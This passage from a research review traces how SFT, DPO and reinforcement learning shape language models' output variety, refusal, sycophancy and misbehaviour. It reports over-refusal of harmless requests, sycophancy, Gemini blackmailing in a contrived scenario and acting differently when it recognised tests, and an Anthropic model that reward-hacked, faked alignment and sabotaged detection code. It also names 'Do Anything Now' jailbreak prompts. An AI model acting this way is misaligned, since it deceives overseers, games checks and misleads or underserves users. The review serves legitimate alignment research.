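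| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7% | 93% |

In both full recipes, SFT removed more variety than DPO. DPO had less to remove in the Think line because SFT had already made the answers similar. Karouzos and colleagues connect this to the SFT data, since two models wrote the Think answers while the Instruct answers came from a wider range of sources. The comparison does not isolate the number of teachers, because the two datasets also differ in their requests and in whether they include reasoning. In addition, SFT for the Instruct line began from the Think SFT model and restored a median of 40% of the variety that model had lost.

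Wording did not lose variety in the same way. In stories by the Think model, the measure of vocabulary variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while that of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Turning off the model's reasoning before it answered made it less accurate on hard tasks but did not generally restore the lost variety.

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. To find out how much, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the decline remained, so most of the lost variety had come from wrong programs. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on IFEval, 83%, so the models' correct answers to these tasks had also become less varied.

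The loss of variety matters in practice when someone samples several answers and picks the most common one. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, and its 16 answers were so similar that the extra samples added almost no information. In creative writing, the loss of variety is harder to justify as the removal of errors. The base model's 16 stories were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct ones and the post-trained models' to about 2.6, although the judge nearly always preferred the post-trained models' stories when comparing them individually.

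## Refusal of harmful requests, stage by stage

The most complete record of refusal across training stages comes from Olmo 3. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve of the 7B checkpoints. They gave each model 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, two public collections of harmful requests, and took one answer to each. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave substantive help with the request. The table gives the unsafe rate, which is the share of answers judged to give such help.

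| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only, precise instructions | 10.3% | 13.9% |
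| Reinforcement learning only, mixed data | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only, code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only, maths | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only, general data | 55.7% | 59.3% |

SFT produced nearly all of the improvement in both lines. The Instruct line had two rounds of SFT because it started from the Think SFT model. The first round lowered the SORRY-Bench rate from 39.0% to 8.9%, and the second lowered it to 3.0%. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the two SFT sets contained about 90,000 and 110,000 safety prompts, or 4% and 5% of the total. Latif and colleagues also tested three commercial assistants, which scored between 3.4% and 5.5%, so SFT alone brought a small open model to about their level on this test.

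The rate of unsafe answers rose after DPO in both lines. On SORRY-Bench, Instruct's unsafe answers increased only from 13 to 23, and a second run of the SFT checkpoint with the same settings gave a rate of 3.9% instead of 3.0%. The evidence from AILuminate is stronger, since unsafe answers rose from about 58 to 107, a difference of four standard errors if one treats the two sets of answers as independent samples. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate on SORRY-Bench, but on AILuminate only for the Think model.

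The choice of judge changes the numbers considerably. SORRY-Bench's own judge classified 14.2% of the Instruct model's answers as compliant after SFT, 24.9% after DPO and 24.1% after reinforcement learning. By this measure too, DPO made the model more compliant, but reinforcement learning reversed almost none of the increase.

At every stage, the Think model gave more harmful help than the Instruct model. The two were trained on different data, so reasoning may not be the cause. Latif and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning, using the same weights. Turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the increase for the largest model was not statistically significant. Some of the difference between Think and Instruct may therefore come from reasoning before answering, regardless of what training taught the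 model about refusal.

### What a base model's unsafe rate measures

The judge counts an answer as safe if it contains no substantive harmful help, so rambling or unrelated text passes along with refusals. The base model's unsafe rate of 39% therefore doesn't show that it refused the other 61% of requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports that base checkpoints almost never refused, while their instruction-tuned versions refused reliably. It concludes that models acquire safety largely at the instruction-tuning stage.

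The unsafe rate combines two quantities:

unsafe rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of the remaining answers that give real help

If the Olmo 3 base model never refused, its 39% unsafe rate is how often it managed to help with harmful requests. To reach 3.0% with the same ability, it would have to refuse 92% of them. But training usually makes a model better at answering too. Reinforcement learning on general data raised the unsafe rate to 55.7%, probably because the model had become more competent and had no training in refusal. A model that capable would have to refuse 95% of harmful requests to reach 3.0%. The fall in the unsafe rate therefore understates how much refusal SFT added.

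The same formula makes the 10.3% for reinforcement learning on precise instructions hard to interpret. The model may have refused more often, or it may have met the formatting constraints with answers of little use. Latif and colleagues do not report refusals separately for these models, and they caution that the five models differ in both data and objectives.

### Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes

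A model can also reach a low unsafe rate by refusing everything. K2-V2 70B Instruct, a comparison model in the Olmo 3 report, refused 99.6% of the harmful requests in the WildJailbreak test and answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. The test contains 2,000 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, all written in the style of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The report, by Ettinger and colleagues, gives both scores after each stage.

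| Model | Measure | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | Harmful requests refused | 80.9% | 72.5% | 69.1% |
| 7B Instruct | Harmless requests answered | 88.1% | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| 7B Think | Harmful requests refused | 23.4% | 27.5% | 39.0% |
| 7B Think | Harmless requests answered | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

For the Instruct model, DPO reduced refusals of harmful requests by 8 points and needless refusals by about as much, from 11.9% to 3.6%. To separate general caution from the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, we can divide the odds of refusing a harmful request by the odds of refusing a harmless one. This ratio is (0.809 / 0.191) / (0.119 / 0.881), or about 31, after SFT. It rises to about 71 after DPO and 110 after reinforcement learning. By this measure, the model got better at distinguishing the requests while becoming more willing to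 answer both. The later ratios are uncertain because the model refused only a handful of the 250 harmless requests at those stages. A developer who considers one harmful answer much worse than one needless refusal might still prefer the SFT checkpoint.

The Think model became more cautious at both later stages, with little effect on harmless requests. At 32B, lengthening reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps raised refusal of harmful requests from 25.6% to 71.7%, and the share of harmless requests answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%. This stage's training prompts covered maths, code, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. Reinforcement learning can evidently greatly increase or decrease refusal without a reward designed for it.

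The effect of DPO also depends on the test. On HarmBench, where most requests are undisguised, the 7B Instruct model's share of safe answers rose from 87.7% to 94.3% after DPO. On a set of "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules, its refusal rate fell from 90.0% to 82.9% after DPO and to 75.2% after reinforcement learning. Its average over the safety tests rose only from 89.5 to 89.9 with DPO, while the 32B Instruct model's average fell from 92.1 to 88.9.

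For the 7B Think model, the two studies found opposite effects of DPO on safety. In the Olmo team's evaluation, the average safety score rose from 65.8 to 67.7 with DPO, whereas Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers. The studies used different requests, judges and sampling settings, and it is not clear which difference matters most.

### Safety examples in SFT data

These are released checkpoints, so both the data and the method change from stage to stage. Smaller experiments can hold the method fixed and vary only the examples. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, an early one by Bianchi and colleagues, added safety demonstrations to ordinary SFT data. Latif and colleagues recount that the models became safer but also refused too many harmless requests.

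*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports that when five models were fine-tuned on refusals alone, their refusal of harmful requests reached its maximum within a few steps. Refusal of harmless requests passed 80% by step 10 in three of the models and by step 30 in the other two. Adding helpful examples made the models selective again, but the right proportion varied between models. With 95% helpful examples and 5% refusals, ALLaM refused 92.4% of harmful requests and 17.7% of harmless ones, while Fanar refused 79.0% and 8.6%. With the mixtures the researchers selected, models refused 90% to 93% of harmful requests and 14% to 23% of harmless ones.

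The wording of the refusals matters as well. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' data. A typical safety answer begins with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then gives reasons. Kim and Kim rewrote these answers, moving the stock refusal to the end in some versions and leaving out either the refusal or the reasons in others. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with requests from two harmful sets and two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

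| Safety answers in the SFT data | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

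After training on the usual format, the model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model trained on reasons alone gave instructions for the balloon but still would not explain how to blow up a house. It responded that this was illegal and dangerous, without stating that it could not help. Reasons that named the act, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", instead of referring to "this kind of behavior", gave the best results for harmless requests.

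Kim and Kim argue that the stock phrase leads the model to rely on superficial cues. The target responses to harmful requests in the SFT set all open in nearly the same way, so the model can lower its loss by linking that opening to words such as "blow up" or "shoot". Reasons for refusing differ from request to request, so predicting them requires more attention to what the user wants. For Mistral 7B, replacing the usual format with reasons that named the act raised compliance with harmless requests from 49% to 83% on XSTest and from 55% to 85% on OKTest. It also made the model slightly less safe, as compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 6% on AdvBench and from 0% to 8% on MaliciousInstruct.

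These differences are larger than most of those between the Olmo 3 stages, even though these models were all trained with SFT alone, on the same user requests. A high rate of needless refusal after SFT may therefore come from how the refusals in the training data were written, and is weak evidence of what SFT can achieve.

### Safety training in both stages

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) split training for harmlessness into two phases. In the supervised phase, a model criticised and revised its own answers to harmful requests according to written principles, and the researchers used the revisions for SFT. In the reinforcement phase, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and those comparisons supplied the reward. Human raters judged the model more harmless after the second phase than after the first. The model that drafted and revised the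 answers had already been through RLHF for helpfulness, so the supervised phase does not isolate the effect of SFT.

OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) separated the stages more directly. The method trains a reasoning model to think about a written safety policy before it answers. The researchers compared versions with this safety training in SFT only, in reinforcement learning only, in both and in neither. Safety training in either stage alone gave results between no safety training and the full method, so both stages contributed.

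The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent recipe for the SFT half of this method. The developers gave a model their safety policy along with each request and sampled several answers with reasoning. A second model discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. The SFT examples leave out the policy, so the trained model has to supply the principles itself. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the SFT set at that stage.

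This uses the SFT loss, but a judge has already chosen the answers the model will imitate, much as a judge does in preference optimization.

Developers can also use the two stages for different purposes. *How I Aligned Your Model* used about 92,000 harmful requests for SFT but only 1,758 for DPO. For short harmless requests, it used about 25,000 examples for SFT and 14,909 pairs for DPO. The DPO set thus had more than eight times as many pairs favouring an answer to a short harmless request as pairs favouring a refusal. If compliance rises after a DPO stage like this, the developers may have intended it to correct needless refusals.

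### Whether DPO itself weakens refusal

DPO can strengthen either refusal or compliance, depending on which answer the preference data favour. If the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one gives harmful help, training raises the odds of refusing. In Olmo 3, safety prompts made up about 10% of the Instruct comparisons, twice their share of the SFT set. But for many pairs, as with the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues assumed that Qwen3 32B's answer was better than Qwen3 0.6B's, so whether the chosen answer was a refusal depended on how the two models happened to respond.

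That assumption is risky for disguised requests. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused only 12.6% of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, so many chosen answers to such requests probably complied. For undisguised requests, the rule may favour safety. Latif and colleagues found unsafe rates of 47.1% for Qwen3 0.6B without reasoning and 18.3% for the 8B version, so the larger model's answer would often be the safer one. This could explain why the Instruct model improved on HarmBench after DPO while getting worse on jailbreaks, but not the rise that Latif and colleagues measured on undisguised requests.

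*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the study that introduced this way of building pairs, found a similar pattern. DPO on pairs from a larger and a smaller model lowered average safety slightly below the SFT model's, and DPO on the original Tülu 3 comparisons lowered it further. The researchers suspect that the mix of prompts, which both datasets shared, caused the drop. One model, trained to prefer Qwen 3B's answers over Qwen 1.5B's, refused more often than the Tülu 3 model but was easier to jailbreak. Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the trained model may have learned that weakness along with Qwen 3B's strengths.

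Training can also weaken refusal without any examples that favour harmful help. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), 1B models refused about 88% of harmful requests after the same SFT, which included safety examples. DPO on 60,000 general comparisons then reduced refusal by 24 to 38 points, depending on the last text each model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers reduced it by 6 to 17 points, even with a KL penalty. Neither reward concerned safety, and since the arithmetic training also reduced refusal, the loss cannot be specific to DPO.

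The loss may be this large only in weak models. The models tested had completed only about 49 billion tokens of pretraining and scored close to chance on a multiple-choice knowledge test. When Lu and colleagues started from a checkpoint trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the model still refused 99.7% of AdvBench requests and 85% of the harmful requests in XSTest after the same DPO. They also detected refusals mainly from stock phrases near the start of an answer, so a model that lost a refusal did not always give harmful help.

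These results suggest that the drop in refusals comes from the training data rather than from DPO itself. Refusal tends to decline when later training does not reward it, and the decline is probably worse when the chosen answers come from a permissive model. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would repeat Olmo 3's DPO stage with the same prompts but with a refusal as the chosen answer in every comparison on a harmful request.

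Even preference pairs that favour refusal may not teach it to a model that almost never refuses to begin with. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three failed attempts to teach refusal by DPO before any safety SFT. In one, each pair contrasted a good refusal with harmful help the model had given. Training accuracy reached nearly 100% with a margin of 1.0, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

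Low starting odds could explain this. At the β of 0.1 used in that attempt, a margin of 1.0 multiplies the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. Odds of one in a million would rise only to about one in 45, so the model would still nearly always comply.

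## Evidence from production models

Most of the experiments so far used open models, whose developers release checkpoints from each training stage. Companies that sell assistants rarely do this, and their training recipes may differ in ways that matter. But in 2025 and 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts that trace behaviours of their own models to particular stages. Google DeepMind's account points to SFT, while several others point to rewards.

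### Gemini with SFT only

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short post from 2026, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions whose training stopped after SFT. The researchers made the SFT-only versions by training the pretrained models on the Gemini SFT data mixture, then ran the same tests on both sets of models.

| Test | What the model receives | What the researchers measured |
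|---|---|---|
| Alignment dilemmas | One prompt posing a dilemma, adapted from the auditing tool Petri | Share of wrong decisions, and how often the model noticed it was in a test |
| Refusal | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful | Share of unsafe responses, and share of needless refusals |
| Reward hacking | A coding task to speed up an algorithm, timed by a script the model cannot edit | Share of attempts that cheat in some way |
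| User traffic | 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from Google's AI Studio | Share of responses or reasoning that judge models flag |

The researchers also ran ODCV, a published benchmark that tests whether agents break constraints to reach a goal. They called the scores "remarkably similar" across the tests, which they had not expected. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT rather than from other stages such as reinforcement learning.

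Pretraining plus SFT is sufficient for these scores, and the later stages add little. The comparison includes no base-model scores, so it cannot show how much pretraining and SFT each contribute. Later training could also cause changes that cancel out in the averages, such as making a model stricter about one kind of request and more lenient about another.

Google DeepMind does not extend the claim to other model families and warns that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. One reader of the post suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, in which case better rewards could have a larger effect. Another asked whether "SFT" included training on answers that a model had written under a special system prompt, a form of context distillation.

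Some of the tests are also too imprecise to detect small differences. The researchers believe that many of the flags on user traffic are false alarms. Suppose the judges wrongly flag 1% of good responses and catch every bad one. If the true rate of bad behaviour doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the flagged share would rise only from 1.1% to 1.2%, and chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size even with 50,000 responses from each model. Scores on the staged dilemmas may also partly measure how the model interprets the test. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Gemini behaved worse in some evaluations when it recognised them, because it treated them as tests of strategic ability.

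### The same prompts with different answers

In a follow-up post from June 2026, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind reported that when SFT causes an unwanted behaviour, deleting the SFT examples that show it often works surprisingly badly as a fix. The post examines three traits that Gemini shows after SFT alone. The first is date confusion, in which the model is asked to summarise a document from 2026 and doubts that it is really that year. The second is blackmail in a highly contrived scenario where an AI agent has compromising information about someone. The third is negative emotion, which the researchers measured by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong and having a judge rate its distress from 0 to 10.

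To find the source of these traits, the researchers combined parts of the Gemini and Olmo 3 pipelines. They randomly sampled 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on four different sets of answers to them. One set was Olmo's own, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the other three.

Flash showed both date confusion and blackmail when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when trained on Olmo's answers to the same prompts. Training on Kimi's or GLM's answers also moved Flash's scores towards those of the model that wrote them. Flash doubted the date less often than its teachers did and resorted to blackmail more often, so it did not simply copy them.

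Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and it hardly depended on the source of the answers. After training on the same data, the Olmo base model showed much less negative emotion than Flash, so pretraining also played some part.

The researchers then changed the answers to only some of the prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. The table shows how treating these prompts separately affected date confusion.

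| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini | Present |
| Prompts deleted | Olmo | Absent |

Replacing the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. This makes sense because Olmo's replacement answers give the model several hundred examples of taking a date at face value. After deletion, the model has no examples either way, so it generalises from Gemini's answers to all the other prompts, which are apparently enough to produce the trait.

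Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led either model to play a role. The researchers think that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that a student model picks up this tendency. Other small sets had an effect too. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts from a safety dataset that Gemini or Olmo had refused raised the blackmail score of a model otherwise trained on Olmo's answers. This suggests that role-play is not the only way a student model learns to blackmail.

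These results rule out some explanations for date confusion and blackmail. Pretraining cannot have fixed the two traits, because Flash lost them when it trained on Olmo's answers. The choice of prompts cannot be responsible, because it stayed the same. The results also count against subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data, at least in the form that requires both models to start from the same initial weights, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. Two explanations remain plausible. The other answers may contain mild versions of the trait that a filter misses, or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it is, as the persona selection model proposes.

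The post describes its results as preliminary. In the blackmail test, Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity, so its limited ability partly explains why it didn't blackmail anyone. But after training on Olmo's answers, Flash noticed the opportunity only slightly less often and was less likely to act on it than the other versions, so a loss of ability cannot explain the whole effect.

### Inheritance from earlier models

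Gemini 3.1 Pro had completed all of Google's post-training before it wrote any of these answers, so SFT on them may have passed on effects of Pro's reinforcement learning to Flash. Behaviour attributed to Flash's SFT may therefore have originated in Pro's reinforcement learning.

Suppose a developer's first model gives unsafe answers to 20% of harmful requests after SFT and 5% after reinforcement learning. The finished model then writes the SFT answers for a second model, which scores 5% after SFT and still 5% after reinforcement learning. Comparing the second model's checkpoints would attribute all of the improvement to SFT and none to reinforcement learning. But if the developer had never used reinforcement learning, the first model would have stayed at 20%, and the second would probably have scored about the same. Anyone measuring a stage's effect by removing it therefore has to decide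 whether to remove it from the teacher's training too.

This inheritance would explain why Gemini's SFT-only versions resemble the production models, but Google DeepMind has not shown that the teacher's traits came from reinforcement learning. They could have come from the teacher's own SFT data, and so from an even earlier model. A direct test would be to train two students on the same prompts, one with answers from the teacher's SFT checkpoint and one with answers from the final teacher model.

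OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that a reward introduced and SFT data may have passed on. The company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. By GPT-5.4, the habit was most common in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

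The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same task without them. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. OpenAI reuses answers sampled during reinforcement learning as SFT data, which is why it then found many examples containing the two words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did.

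This is good evidence that the reward started the habit, because the researchers could compare the scores it gave to answers to the same task. The evidence that SFT passed the habit on to GPT-5.5 is weaker. That model started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the same reward may also have reinforced the habit directly, and the post doesn't report training a version of GPT-5.5 on cleaned SFT data.

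Mentions of goblins are easy to search for, but other traits can be harder to detect in training data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that both the prompts and the model that generates synthetic training data affect the traits a student model acquires, even when the data look clean. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that estimate how much each example influences a behaviour instead of judging its text. The behaviour tested was a preference, such as a liking for a certain animal, that one model passes to another through sequences of numbers. Removing whole examples worked inconsistently across models and preferences, but removing individual tokens worked much better.

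### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by praising weak work or dropping a correct answer when they object. It is the behaviour researchers most often blame on preference optimization. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began the rollback three days later.

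OpenAI trained these models with supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people or existing models, then with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weights on reward signals can reverse the preferred answer. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering one 3 points higher. With weights of 90% and 10%, the candid answer leads by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. With weights of 70% and 30%, it trails by 0.2, so training pushes towards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

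From OpenAI's account, a new reward seems the most likely cause of the model's sycophancy, but the account doesn't isolate the reward's effect. Each update involved new post-training, and this one also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no results from removing one change at a time. Its other checks missed the sycophancy partly because they measured something similar to the new reward. A small group of users tried the model before launch and liked it, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI didn't require a sycophancy test before launch.

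### Why comparisons can reward agreement

Two years earlier, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. To look for a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, but people also tended to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

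"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model preferred a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic one 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no access to fact-checking tools, also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

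A judge can prefer corrections on average and still train a model to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, and considers how it changes as optimization gets stronger. Summing the formula for the optimal model over all agreeing answers and all correcting ones gives

new odds of agreeing = reference odds × A / C

where A is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and C is the same average over its correcting answers. Suppose every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% are clumsy and score 0, and 10% are persuasive and score 2, so their average score is only 0.2. At β = 1, A is 1.64 and C is 2.72, so the odds of agreeing fall by 40%. At β = 0.25, A is 299 and C is 54.6, so the odds of agreeing rise more than fivefold. Strong optimization finds the few persuasive answers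 and makes them common.

During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes, but not every form of sycophancy increased. Sharma and colleagues noted that the model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so pretraining and SFT had probably contributed. They also argued that if the reward had strongly discouraged sycophancy, training should have removed it, but the sycophancy remained.

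Later work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than this research implied. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate agreement from agreement with claims that should be corrected. For each of three sets of human comparisons, they subtracted the share of pairs in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points for Anthropic's comparisons, 8.6 for votes on the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries. The difference was often largest where agreement was right, as with valid factual claims. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference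 for agreement therefore seems to depend partly on who judges the answers and what they are asked to decide.

Judge models can introduce the same pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B on rules that favoured each of 20 values, and separately on rules that favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in models trained to favour the values, 36.9% in those trained to favour the opposites, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause inappropriate agreement, so the average effect of an ordinary rule is probably smaller.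 By comparison, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 finished models, without any further training.

### Sycophancy at each stage

If preference optimization were the main source of sycophancy, SFT checkpoints should show much less of it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open model families. The first test measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a maths or medical question under pressure, the second measures agreement with the user's stated opinions, and the third measures excessive validation in personal advice. Scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

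| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
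| Validating in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference optimization raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. SFT had by far the largest effect on validation in advice, adding 27 to 35 points. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the SFT checkpoints' sycophancy scores were always at least 92% of the scores after preference optimization. That figure understates the effect of later training in some cases, because it includes sycophancy the base model already had. Olmo 3's agreement with opinions rose by 21.9 points from the base model to the final one, and 11.7 of those points came from the last stage, reinforcement learning. Some of the sycophancy credited to SFT may also come from the models that wrote the SFT answers.

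DPO had a much larger effect on Olmo 3 7B in a different test. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, then pushed back with 11 different objections. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In the test by Yang and colleagues, which used up to four escalating rebuttals, the SFT model already gave in 60% of the time, which may have left less room for an increase. Both studies found that DPO made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to give in.

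The cause in Olmo 3 was the choice of teachers. About half of its DPO pairs contrast an answer from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO on these pairs alone raised the trained model's rate to 35%. When Blank and colleagues made the smaller model's answers the chosen ones instead, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 models they trained on pairs from different teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast with the rejected answers mattered.

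The data contain almost no examples of sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one exchange, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrects a fact, none of them sycophantic. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect. Google DeepMind found that filtering failed in the same way with SFT, so a developer can pass on a teacher model's sycophancy through either SFT or preference optimization without intentionally rewarding agreement. Replacing the answers in Tülu 3's comparisons with those of the two Qwen models also more than doubled the rate of sycophancy.

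### Misbehaviour that spreads from rewards

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can create broad misbehaviour comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. They started with a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then ran reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. One trick was to end the program early with the code that signals success, so that no test could fail.

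The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time.

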